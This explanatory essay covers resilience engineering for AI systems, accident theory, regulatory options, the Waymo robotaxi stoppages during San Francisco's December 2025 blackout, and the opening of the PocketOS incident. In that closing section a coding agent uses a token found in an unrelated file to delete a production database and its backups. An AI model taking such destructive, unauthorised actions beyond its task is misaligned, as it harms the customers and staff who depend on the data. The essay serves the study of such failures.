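# Robustness and resilience engineering for AI systems, and how rules can require them

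## Robustness, resilience and how engineers plan for failure

Robustness engineering and resilience engineering cover how to keep a system working in bad conditions, and how to limit the damage and restore service if it fails anyway. Both developed around machines and organisations whose failures can kill people or halt essential services, such as aircraft, nuclear power stations, hospitals and electricity grids. The people who run these systems assume that parts will break, software contains errors and operators make mistakes, and they decide in advance what should happen when these problems occur.

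Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in services of the same kind. An AI model may drive a taxi, place orders on a stock exchange or change records in a company's database. Much of the older engineering applies to these systems, but not all of it, because a trained model fails in ways that a pump or an ordinary program does not. Lawmakers and supervisors want rules that make firms do this engineering, but the engineers and sociologists who study accidents disagree about how much of it anyone can plan.

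### Robustness and resilience in one hospital

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when inputs or conditions differ from those its builders expected. Resilience is the ability of a system and the people who run it to absorb a failure, keep essential functions going and recover.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, to sort referral letters from family doctors. The model marks each letter as urgent or routine, and a clerk books the appointment. One letter arrives as a crooked scan, another misspells a drug, and a third mentions the alarming symptom only in its last line. If the model still sorts them correctly, it is robust to those differences. It may not be robust to other changes, and could start marking urgent cases as routine when the doctors' software supplier changes the layout of the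 letters. What happens to the patients then depends on whether somebody notices within a day or a month, whether nurses can take over the sorting, and whether the hospital kept a record of the letters the model handled. These things make up the hospital's resilience, and nearly all of them lie outside the model.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reliability engineering, which prevents failures before deployment, from resilience engineering, which helps a system recover from failures after deployment. The division is convenient but a little too neat, because recovery also depends on earlier preparation. A hospital, for example, has to train its nurses and set up its records before anything goes wrong.

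Improving one ability can also weaken the other. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of power poles. Composite poles withstand more than wooden ones, but they cost more and are harder to restore once they fail. Similarly, a very accurate referral model could make recovery harder if the nurses sort so few letters by hand that they lose the skill.

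### The engineers' vocabulary

In a *fail-safe* design, a failure puts the system into a state that does little harm, usually a stop. If a hose bursts in a train's air brakes, for example, the pressure drops and the brakes clamp. In the hospital, a fail-safe rule would send any letter that the model cannot read to a nurse, and never to the routine pile.

A *fail-operational* design keeps the essential function going after a failure because stopping would itself be dangerous, as it would for an aircraft in flight. Often the system can do only part of its normal work. Engineers call it *graceful degradation* when a system loses some function or quality instead of failing completely. Most modern cars, for example, split their brake hydraulics into two circuits, so that a leak in one removes only about half of the braking force. A hospital that loses its model might degrade gracefully by having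 nurses pick out the letters about suspected cancer and heart disease while the others wait. That arrangement is also a *fallback*, a way to continue a service, with another system or by hand, when its AI component is lost.

The two brake circuits are an example of *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to perform a function. The main threat to redundancy is *common-cause failure*, in which one event or shared flaw disables several supposedly independent parts. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose joints had a primary and a secondary seal. The failure of the primary seal led to the failure of the secondary one. The secondary seal had also done harm before the launch, because it led managers to believe that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch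 even if one seal failed. The calculations that favour redundancy hold only if the parts fail independently, and researchers have since tested that assumption on AI models.

The *blast radius* is everything that a single failure or wrong action can damage. A model that is only allowed to label letters has a small blast radius, while one allowed to cancel appointments in forty hospitals has a large one. *Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version or state, such as last month's model. Two measures of a restoration are *recovery time*, which is how long it takes, and *recovery point*, which is how old the restored data are at the time of the failure. If the booking database fails at ten in the morning and staff restore it by noon from the midnight copy, the recovery time is two hours, and ten hours of bookings are lost.

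### Rebound from a fault, adaptation to a surprise

Each of these devices is designed for a failure that somebody has imagined. A school of safety researchers, who held their first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in 2004, studied how to handle unforeseen failures. They called their subject resilience engineering, and its two best-known figures are Erik Hollnagel and David Woods.

"Resilience" had two meanings before the resilience engineering school began. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel traces the word from timber that takes a sudden load without breaking to the ecology of the 1970s. Ecologists came to distinguish a system that returns to its steady state after a disturbance from one that can absorb a disturbance before it starts behaving differently. Hollnagel's own definitions changed in a similar way. In 2006 he and his colleagues described resilience as the ability to maintain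 or regain a stable state after a mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 the definition was the ability of a system to adjust its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it sustains required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions.

Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorted the uses of the word into four concepts:

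- Rebound is the return to equilibrium after a shock, as when the hospital restores its model from a backup.
- Robustness is often what people mean by resilience, and a model that copes with bad scans has it.
- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. Nurses show it if the model fails during an epidemic and they borrow staff and invent a quicker way of sorting.
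- Sustained adaptability belongs to organisations and networks whose structure lets them go on adapting as conditions change, through new suppliers, new staff and new models.

Most of Woods's work concerns the third of these concepts. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he starts from the fact that every system has finite resources and therefore limits, which are uncertain and keep shifting. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past its limits. He argues for monitoring saturation, which is how much of its capacity to respond a system has already used on current events. He describes three patterns of breakdown. In the first, decompensation, problems grow faster than the organisation can respond. In the second, groups work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals in ways that make the others' work harder. In the third, organisations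 keep using outdated approaches, as NASA did before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when managers under schedule pressure discounted signs that the system was operating well outside its limits.

Woods also argues in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) that managers tend to undervalue this capacity because people close to the work constantly catch small failures, so smoothly that the difficulty goes unnoticed. The clerk who moves a misfiled letter to the urgent pile is part of the hospital's resilience, but the model's accuracy figures don't include her work, and a manager who wants to save money may well cut her post.

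Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, names four abilities that a resilient organisation needs. It must be able to respond, which means detecting an event, judging it important enough to act on, knowing how and when to act, and having the resources to do so. It must monitor, using indicators that change before trouble starts. It must anticipate developments beyond its current operations, such as new technology or legislation. It must learn from what goes well as much as from accidents. Hollnagel offers a questionnaire that rates each ability from "excellent" to "missing". The right balance depends on the organisation. A fire brigade, for example, needs the ability to respond more than it needs long-range foresight. He judges that nearly all organisations put some effort into responding and very few put serious effort into anticipating. Hollnagel (2020), in *How to Measure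 and Manage Systemic Potentials*, keeps the same four abilities and calls them "potentials".

Hollnagel concludes too quickly that a resilient organisation is also safe, on the grounds that nothing can go right and go wrong at the same time. The hospital can process every letter on schedule and still send a cancer patient to the back of the queue. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees can compromise safety while very reliably doing jobs that serve goals such as production. The evidence is also limited, because Woods and his colleagues draw mainly on case studies of emergency rooms, military units, mission control and internet companies. Such studies show how people adapt, but they provide much less evidence of how often adaptation succeeds or how much safety a given investment in it would add.

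### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about what planning can achieve. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed an argument based on two properties of technical systems. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly changes others, with little slack in between. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures combine and spread before operators can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought the system's design made them inevitable.

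Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safety devices does not solve the problem, because they make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should do without complex, tightly coupled technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic.

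The reply came from researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied what air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations with long safety records had in common. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and his co-authors later listed five traits of such organisations: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the theory's proponents believe that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human frailty and be more rational than its members. This is the more often cited of the two theories in writing on health care, according to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a page on PSNet, a US government site for patient safety.

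Neither side can prove its case with examples, because the same events can support both. Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's own history of near-misses with nuclear weapons could equally show luck or good defences. They also find deeper faults in both theories. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, and the chart predicts accidents badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the dangerous corner, yet commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he placed fairly low, has a long record of deaths. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they failed. He also warned that computers' inability to read dates correctly after 1999 could cause a cascade of failures, but IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) notes that the repair succeeded.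 This is only partial evidence against him, because engineers knew about the fault and its date years ahead.

The high-reliability researchers studied systems that are not tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. These cases show that loose coupling works well, but they give little guidance for systems that must be tightly coupled.

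This third position is the most useful one for people who build or regulate AI systems, because it treats coupling as a design choice. Engineers can often remove a hazard, separate parts or add slack rather than rely on redundancy, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of failure. As Dulac and colleagues remark, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without a complete list of the ways in which a ship may sink. However, slack reduces efficiency. A hospital that lets its model book appointments directly will work faster than one that adds slack by placing a clerk between the model and the bookings.

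### What is different about AI components

Engineers commonly define reliability as the ability of a system to perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) starts from this definition and shows why it is hard to apply to an AI model. The first difficulty is specifying the required functions. Nobody can write down in full what the referral model should do with every possible letter, which is why it is trained on examples. Without a complete specification, testers can sample the model's behaviour but cannot check it against a list. Mishra and colleagues add that a model's performance depends on its surroundings far more than that of ordinary software does, and that some of its errors may be impossible to remove.

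The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model usually chooses each next word by a weighted random draw, so it may classify the same letter as urgent on Monday and routine on Tuesday. A single correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce an error that harmed a patient.

*Silent degradation* is a fall in the quality of a system's outputs while it still responds on time and appears to work normally. Unlike a failing pump, which usually stops or leaks, a failing model goes on producing fluent, well-formed answers. Mishra and colleagues compare the effect to rapid ageing, as the world comes to differ from the model's training data. For example, a program that classifies the mood of social media posts can fail when new slang appears. Hardware faults can also cause silent degradation. Lin and Zhang give the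 example of memory errors in the processors behind a medical scanner, which distort the analysis of images without causing a crash. The usual measures of reliability can miss silent degradation. Mishra and colleagues apply measures such as the mean time between failures to status data from OpenAI and other providers, but such data mostly record outages and error messages, so a service that gave prompt but wrong answers would score well.

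Copies of a model are identical, so they share every flaw. A spare pump helps because two pumps of the same make wear out at different times. A second copy of a hospital's referral model will take over if the first computer crashes, but it will misread a new letter layout exactly as the first one did, and so will the copies in every other hospital that bought the product. Ordinary software has this weakness too, but a programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, whereas a trained model has no such line.

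The last difference concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent can complete many steps in the time a person needs to read the first one. Unless the design forces the agent to wait, human supervision can then protect only what it has not yet touched. In Perrow's terms, the coupling is tighter because there is no longer a pause in which somebody might notice the mistake. Lin and Zhang describe how errors can spread in such systems from bad data to a faulty model, then to the applications that depend on it, and finally to the coordination between agents. Their chapter, like the work of Mishra and colleagues, is mainly a framework with illustrations, which shows where failures can arise but not how often they do.

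### How a rule can require engineering

Precautions against rare failures cost money and slow a product down, and a firm that skips them may go years without an accident. Governments can still require them in several ways, and most laws combine more than one.

A rule can prescribe a feature, such as a switch on every referral model that lets staff return to manual sorting. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a rule, but firms can also comply without becoming safer. If the law required a backup model, for example, a firm could install a second copy of the same one. Woods offers another objection to prescription. He argues that pressure to work to rule weakens the initiative and mutual help that people rely on when a plan fails. He is writing about pressure within organisations, and his objection applies most strongly to rules that dictate what staff must do. A rule that only requires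 the switch need not restrict how staff act.

A rule can require an outcome and let the firm choose the method. For example, it might require that no urgent referral wait longer than two days, whatever fails. Somebody then has to decide how much delay and harm is tolerable. Dulac and colleagues stress that engineers can inform that decision but cannot settle it, because it is partly moral and political. A regulator who measures only outcomes will also not learn of a weakness until it has hurt someone.

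A required test makes the firm demonstrate that its precautions work. The hospital might switch the model off on an ordinary working day and see whether the nurses keep up. Woods describes internet companies that voluntarily accept small failures, even at busy times, because these show which skills and tools are missing. However, a test covers only the failures its designers thought of, and a single pass is weak evidence when the model's answers vary.

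A licence can make permission to run a system conditional on particular precautions. The licensing authority can allow the system in one hospital, extend the permission later, and suspend it if the operator breaks the terms. This lets the state intervene before any harm occurs, but it works only if the authority has staff who can judge the system.

Under a duty to report, operators must tell an authority about failures, and sometimes about near-misses. In Hollnagel's account, people learn from events that are frequent and similar enough to compare. A single hospital may see too few serious failures to learn from, so operators can learn from pooled reports what none could discover alone. Hollnagel also warns that compiling accident statistics is not the same as learning. Operators also cannot report silent degradation that they have not noticed.

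Finally, liability lets injured people claim compensation and leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which weighs their cost against the claims it expects. The claimant usually has to show what went wrong and that it caused the injury, which is hard when the model may handle the same input correctly the next time.

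## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Driverless taxis rely on the fail-safe stop, in which a car that cannot work out what to do halts and asks for help. Other drivers can usually go round a single stopped car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis then stopped and asked for help at about the same time. They blocked traffic, and in at least three cases they got in the way of firefighters or an ambulance.

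### What the cars did

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account of the cars' behaviour, in a filing of 30 January. The filing answers questions that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry paying passengers, put to the industry after the blackout. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes the software asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that the worker only sends advice and the car does the driving.

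Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but Waymo reported no notable difficulty at them for the first few hours. At about 3 PM it began to call some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and the answers slowed down, so some cars stood at dark intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

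Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the CPUC's term for a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) appears to have counted stops as vehicles when it described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, and the cars in the area averaged nearly two stops each. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Each stop lasted at least 120 seconds, so together they add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars. The true total may be much higher,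 but Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, most crossings went ahead without a long wait. The driving software was therefore fairly robust to the loss of the lights, but the service was much less resilient because it depended on remote workers who could not keep up.

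### Ambulances, fire engines and a telephone line

In January Waymo declined to speculate about what the city's emergency crews had experienced. It said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars by hand.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and trams, replied to the CPUC on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Responders moved stranded cars in at least four of them. Seven incidents involved public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these numbers are too low because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. It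 also admits that its records were not designed for this kind of count and that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

The fire department identified three cases in which a Waymo car had directly hindered its work:

- Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for the crews behind them.
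- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 PM met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 PM, and called again at 5:55 PM to ask when its field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a later one. The city had sent driverless-car companies messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 PM. A dispatcher who rang at 5:43 PM to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

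Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 PM and 8 PM and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally called Waymo's chief executive. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had a similar problem in June 2025, when they called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

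Waymo later conceded part of this at the March hearing, where Sam Cooper, one of its managers, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. SFCTA's account of the hearing gives 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's statement that just under 4% of the stops ended that way. Not all 63 cars were obstructing a road, since Waymo's figure includes cars parked out of the way of traffic.

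Firefighters and police officers in effect became a second backup, moving cars that neither the software nor the remote workers had moved. The blackout that made this backup necessary also weakened it by increasing demand for emergency services. The city's 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%, partly because firefighters had to free people from lifts. City officials and Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that the company relies too much on first responders to clear its cars.

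### How a shared backup overloads

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the trouble could begin so suddenly after hours of apparently normal service. If a company with several thousand cars employs 40 remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer, the workers can clear 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day 1,800 requests arrive an hour, so the workers have time to spare and most cars get an answer almost at once.

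Now a blackout doubles the requests to 3,600 an hour. Each minute 60 arrive and the workers clear 40, so the queue grows by 20. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will take five minutes to reach a worker. After an hour 1,200 cars are waiting, and the wait for a new request has grown from almost nothing to 30 minutes, although demand has only doubled. Even if power returned at that moment and requests fell to 1,800 an hour, the queue would shrink by only 600 an hour and take two more hours to clear.

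Real queues are more complicated. A car that is already waiting does not send a second request from the next intersection, which slows the queue's growth. But stationary cars cause congestion, which can create new situations in which a car needs advice. The order in which workers answer also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. He suspected that Waymo lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, though he called this speculation. He added that a poor system could produce much longer delays than the shortage of workers alone would explain.

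Remote help is cheap because a small staff can serve a large fleet, as long as the cars need help at different times. In a blackout, they need it at the same time because they all run the same software and encounter the same dark traffic lights. Outsiders cannot determine how close Waymo's remote support normally is to its limit. At the hearing, the company's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when Waymo would have enough capacity to respond faster.

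### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue, it should end up in what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, defines this in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not go on.

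The definition covers only the risk of a crash. It does not distinguish between a car parked at the kerb and one blocking the only open lane of a street that a fire engine needs. This omission matters little for one car on an ordinary day, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. But the harm on 20 December came mainly from obstruction, which gets worse as more cars stop and as the traffic behind them becomes more urgent.

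Smith has argued for four years that the concept needs a minimum standard for what counts as an acceptable stop. He wants it in J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation. A level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person in the driver's seat, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Companies present robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat, as level 4. Smith thinks a car deserves that label if it keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description.

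His argument applies closely to the blackout. By Waymo's account, the cars at the dark lights were still on their trips and waiting for permission to continue, so nothing prompted them to look for a safe place to park. Waiting like this for ten seconds harms nobody, but it becomes dangerous when it lasts twenty minutes. A floor could require a car that has received no answer after a set time to clear the lane by itself. Engineers would then have to design for the case in which help never comes. This would be hard, because pulling over in a traffic jam may be impossible, and a wrong move through a dark intersection can kill someone. The floor would still be a better test of a fleet than the present definition, which a car can satisfy while stopped in front of an ambulance.

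### The fixes and the criticisms

After the outage, Waymo added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It also added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for confirmation less often. Waymo said at the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing operational problems.

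In the invented example, marking the region reduces the queue most. If it halved the requests to 1,800 an hour, there would be no queue. The alert lets managers act while the wait is still five minutes. Better sorting could move a request from a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue, though it does not make the queue shorter.

Marking the region removes some protection, because cars then cross more dark intersections without a remote worker's confirmation. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. That may well be reasonable after thousands of successful crossings. However, neither of Waymo's accounts gives a figure for how often a remote worker's answer prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the cars have lost.

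Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's later account supports him on the shortage of help, but it also shows that the software contributed, because a rule written for a small fleet produced the requests for help.

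Koopman is right that an earlier suspension would have helped. By Waymo's timeline, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend, and the ambulance met the stalled car during that time. But suspending a service does not immediately clear the streets. The city received the most incident reports between 6 PM and 8 PM, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A fleet needs time to get out of the way, so the decision to withdraw it has to come before the streets fill up. Withdrawing it also has a drawback, because the blackout had curtailed trains and trams and some people needed another way home.

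Other critics argued that it had been possible to prepare for the event. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was not a rare case because California loses power all the time. Smith and his colleague Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote workers, lost communications and roads blocked by driverless cars.

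Waymo's explanation points to a backlog of requests for remote help, and nearly all the cars eventually drove on. In the first days, several experts had suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone network and with it the link to the remote workers. That would be worse than a backlog, and it might happen in an earthquake. The fleet would then have no remote help at all, and a message marking the region as blacked out might not reach the cars either.

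Waymo told the CPUC that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in new rules. It also opposed a required response time for the support staff who help passengers. Waymo said that a fixed standard would hinder innovation because staffing levels and response times change as a fleet grows and as the cars need less human help. The same argument would apply to the separate group of workers who advise the cars. It is a fair objection to a rule that sets the number of workers, but it is much weaker against a rule about results, such as a limit on how long a car may block a lane, because the company could meet that limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

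San Francisco wanted regulators to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in joint exercises. It also wanted data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo at first claimed that all such figures were confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how little the company said in public at a CPUC conference on 9 January, three weeks before it released the totals. The city still could not see the details it needed to find out, for example, whether cars tend to stall near fire stations.

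### What California requires now

By the time of the blackout, the state legislature had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 (2024), which was to take effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV adopted much broader rules on 28 April 2026, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its rules on emergency response also took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

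Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. They must also give responders a way to override the car and move it by hand, and update their plans for dealing with emergency crews every year. If Waymo had met the 30-second limit on 20 December, dispatchers would have saved most of the two and a half hours they spent on the telephone. But the limit applies only to answering calls, and the ambulance crew also needed somebody to move the car.

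The second new duty concerns *emergency geofences*, temporary boundaries around an emergency. Under AB 1777, as CalMatters summarises it, an emergency official can send a company a message that identifies an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. An earlier California DMV draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area. Companies and others objected that this went beyond the act, and the DMV changed the definition so that the manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet". In its public summary, the department still describes the stronger effect, in which cars inside the area must leave and others may not enter, and warns that violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

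At the Grant Avenue fire, the new rule would have required Waymo to send its instruction by 5:34 PM, two minutes after the city's first message. An instruction to leave does not help much if the car is stuck in traffic or waiting for a remote worker before crossing a junction. Geofences also work better for a single fire than for a blackout across a third of a city, where the cars may have nowhere nearby to go.

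California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires any company that applies to run a commercial service to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. In it, the company must describe what triggers a request for remote help, how long responses take, the average and maximum communication delays, and how it tests its plans for incidents. The definition of a safety case sets no maximum response time, so how much the requirement improves resilience will depend on the reviewers, for example on whether they ask what happens when requests double or accept an average taken from quiet days. The department may consult outside experts during its review.

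The rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and they allow the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and the weather in which it operates. The limit on fleet size is the most relevant to the overload, because the DMV could tie the number of cars to the help available for them. The department has shown that it will restrict a large operator. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then stopped using freeways in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

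Some of these rules may be weaker than they look. The law firm Covington (2026) warns that federal vehicle safety law may override the requirement that cars carry a two-way voice device for emergency crews. AB 1777 also lets police officers issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but critics quoted by Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, note that the act does not specify what happens to the company afterwards.

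The CPUC has done less. It requires a Passenger Safety Plan that explains how a company will protect the people inside its cars. When Waymo applied to extend its service to more of the state, San Diego's public transport operator objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. The commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. But they ruled the objection out of scope in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), because safe operation on the road is the DMV's responsibility and broader policy belongs in the commission's rule-making. They approved the extension on 14 August.

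San Francisco had asked the commission to take up disaster planning early in that rule-making. The proposed decision that followed in September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), deals with exemptions, airports, purpose-built vehicles, the reinstatement of permits and the disclosure of operating areas. None of its headings covers stoppages or emergency plans. It had no legal force until the commissioners voted for it, which they could do on 8 October at the earliest.

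### Fireworks and floods

Robotaxis stalled again three days after the new emergency rules took effect. Several stopped in traffic lanes after the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to city officials and transport advocates cited by CBS News. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same jam. Some robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks, also stuck in the traffic, took hours to reach them.

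The July fireworks caused no power failure, so Waymo's new blackout marking could not have helped. The failure resembled the one in December because the congestion that stopped the cars also delayed the trucks sent to remove them. Unlike the blackout, the fireworks were scheduled in advance. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that on 17 July Mayor Lurie asked the state for standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies. For Fleet Week in October, the city kept robotaxis out of parts of the northern waterfront during the day but still allowed taxis with drivers.

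Heavy rain caused the next stoppage. On 18 November 2026 Waymo cars halted at flooded intersections, and the company paused its San Francisco service only after they had begun to block the streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes. Five days later, more storms were forecast, and Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before they arrived. The suspension began at 4 AM on the Monday, after several days of talks with the city, and Waymo planned to bring the service back gradually as the weather improved.

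A pause of this kind applies the fail-safe stop to the whole fleet, so the cars stop in a depot instead of an intersection. Passengers lose the service, but the cars don't block ambulances. Koopman had recommended this early suspension, which requires no advance in driving software. It does require a warning, which a forecast can give for a storm but not for an earthquake. San Francisco told the CPUC that after an earthquake it would expect gas fires and damaged roads, and that companies should have plans to move their cars quickly off evacuation routes. Koopman made the same point in the week of the blackout, and suggested that Waymo rehearse for a disaster at its test sites with city officials present.

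## The PocketOS database deletion and how an agent's actions can be undone

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The company could not undo the deletion by itself. Stopping an agent after such a deletion does not restore the records, whereas a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place does little further harm once somebody moves it. The people who run software agents therefore also need a way to undo what the agents have done.

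### One request to the cloud provider

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider that stores each database on a *volume*, which is similar to a disk. PocketOS's coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account of what happened, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes away from customers. When a login detail did not match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume. It needed a *token* to do this, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses. Crane did not know that it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

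The agent then sent a single deletion request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway commands. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. This deleted the volume, including the production database that customers were using, and the backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. The company restored it, but on Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them.

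The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April, though some reports give 25 April, the day Crane posted about it. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and he placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database also gives 24 April.

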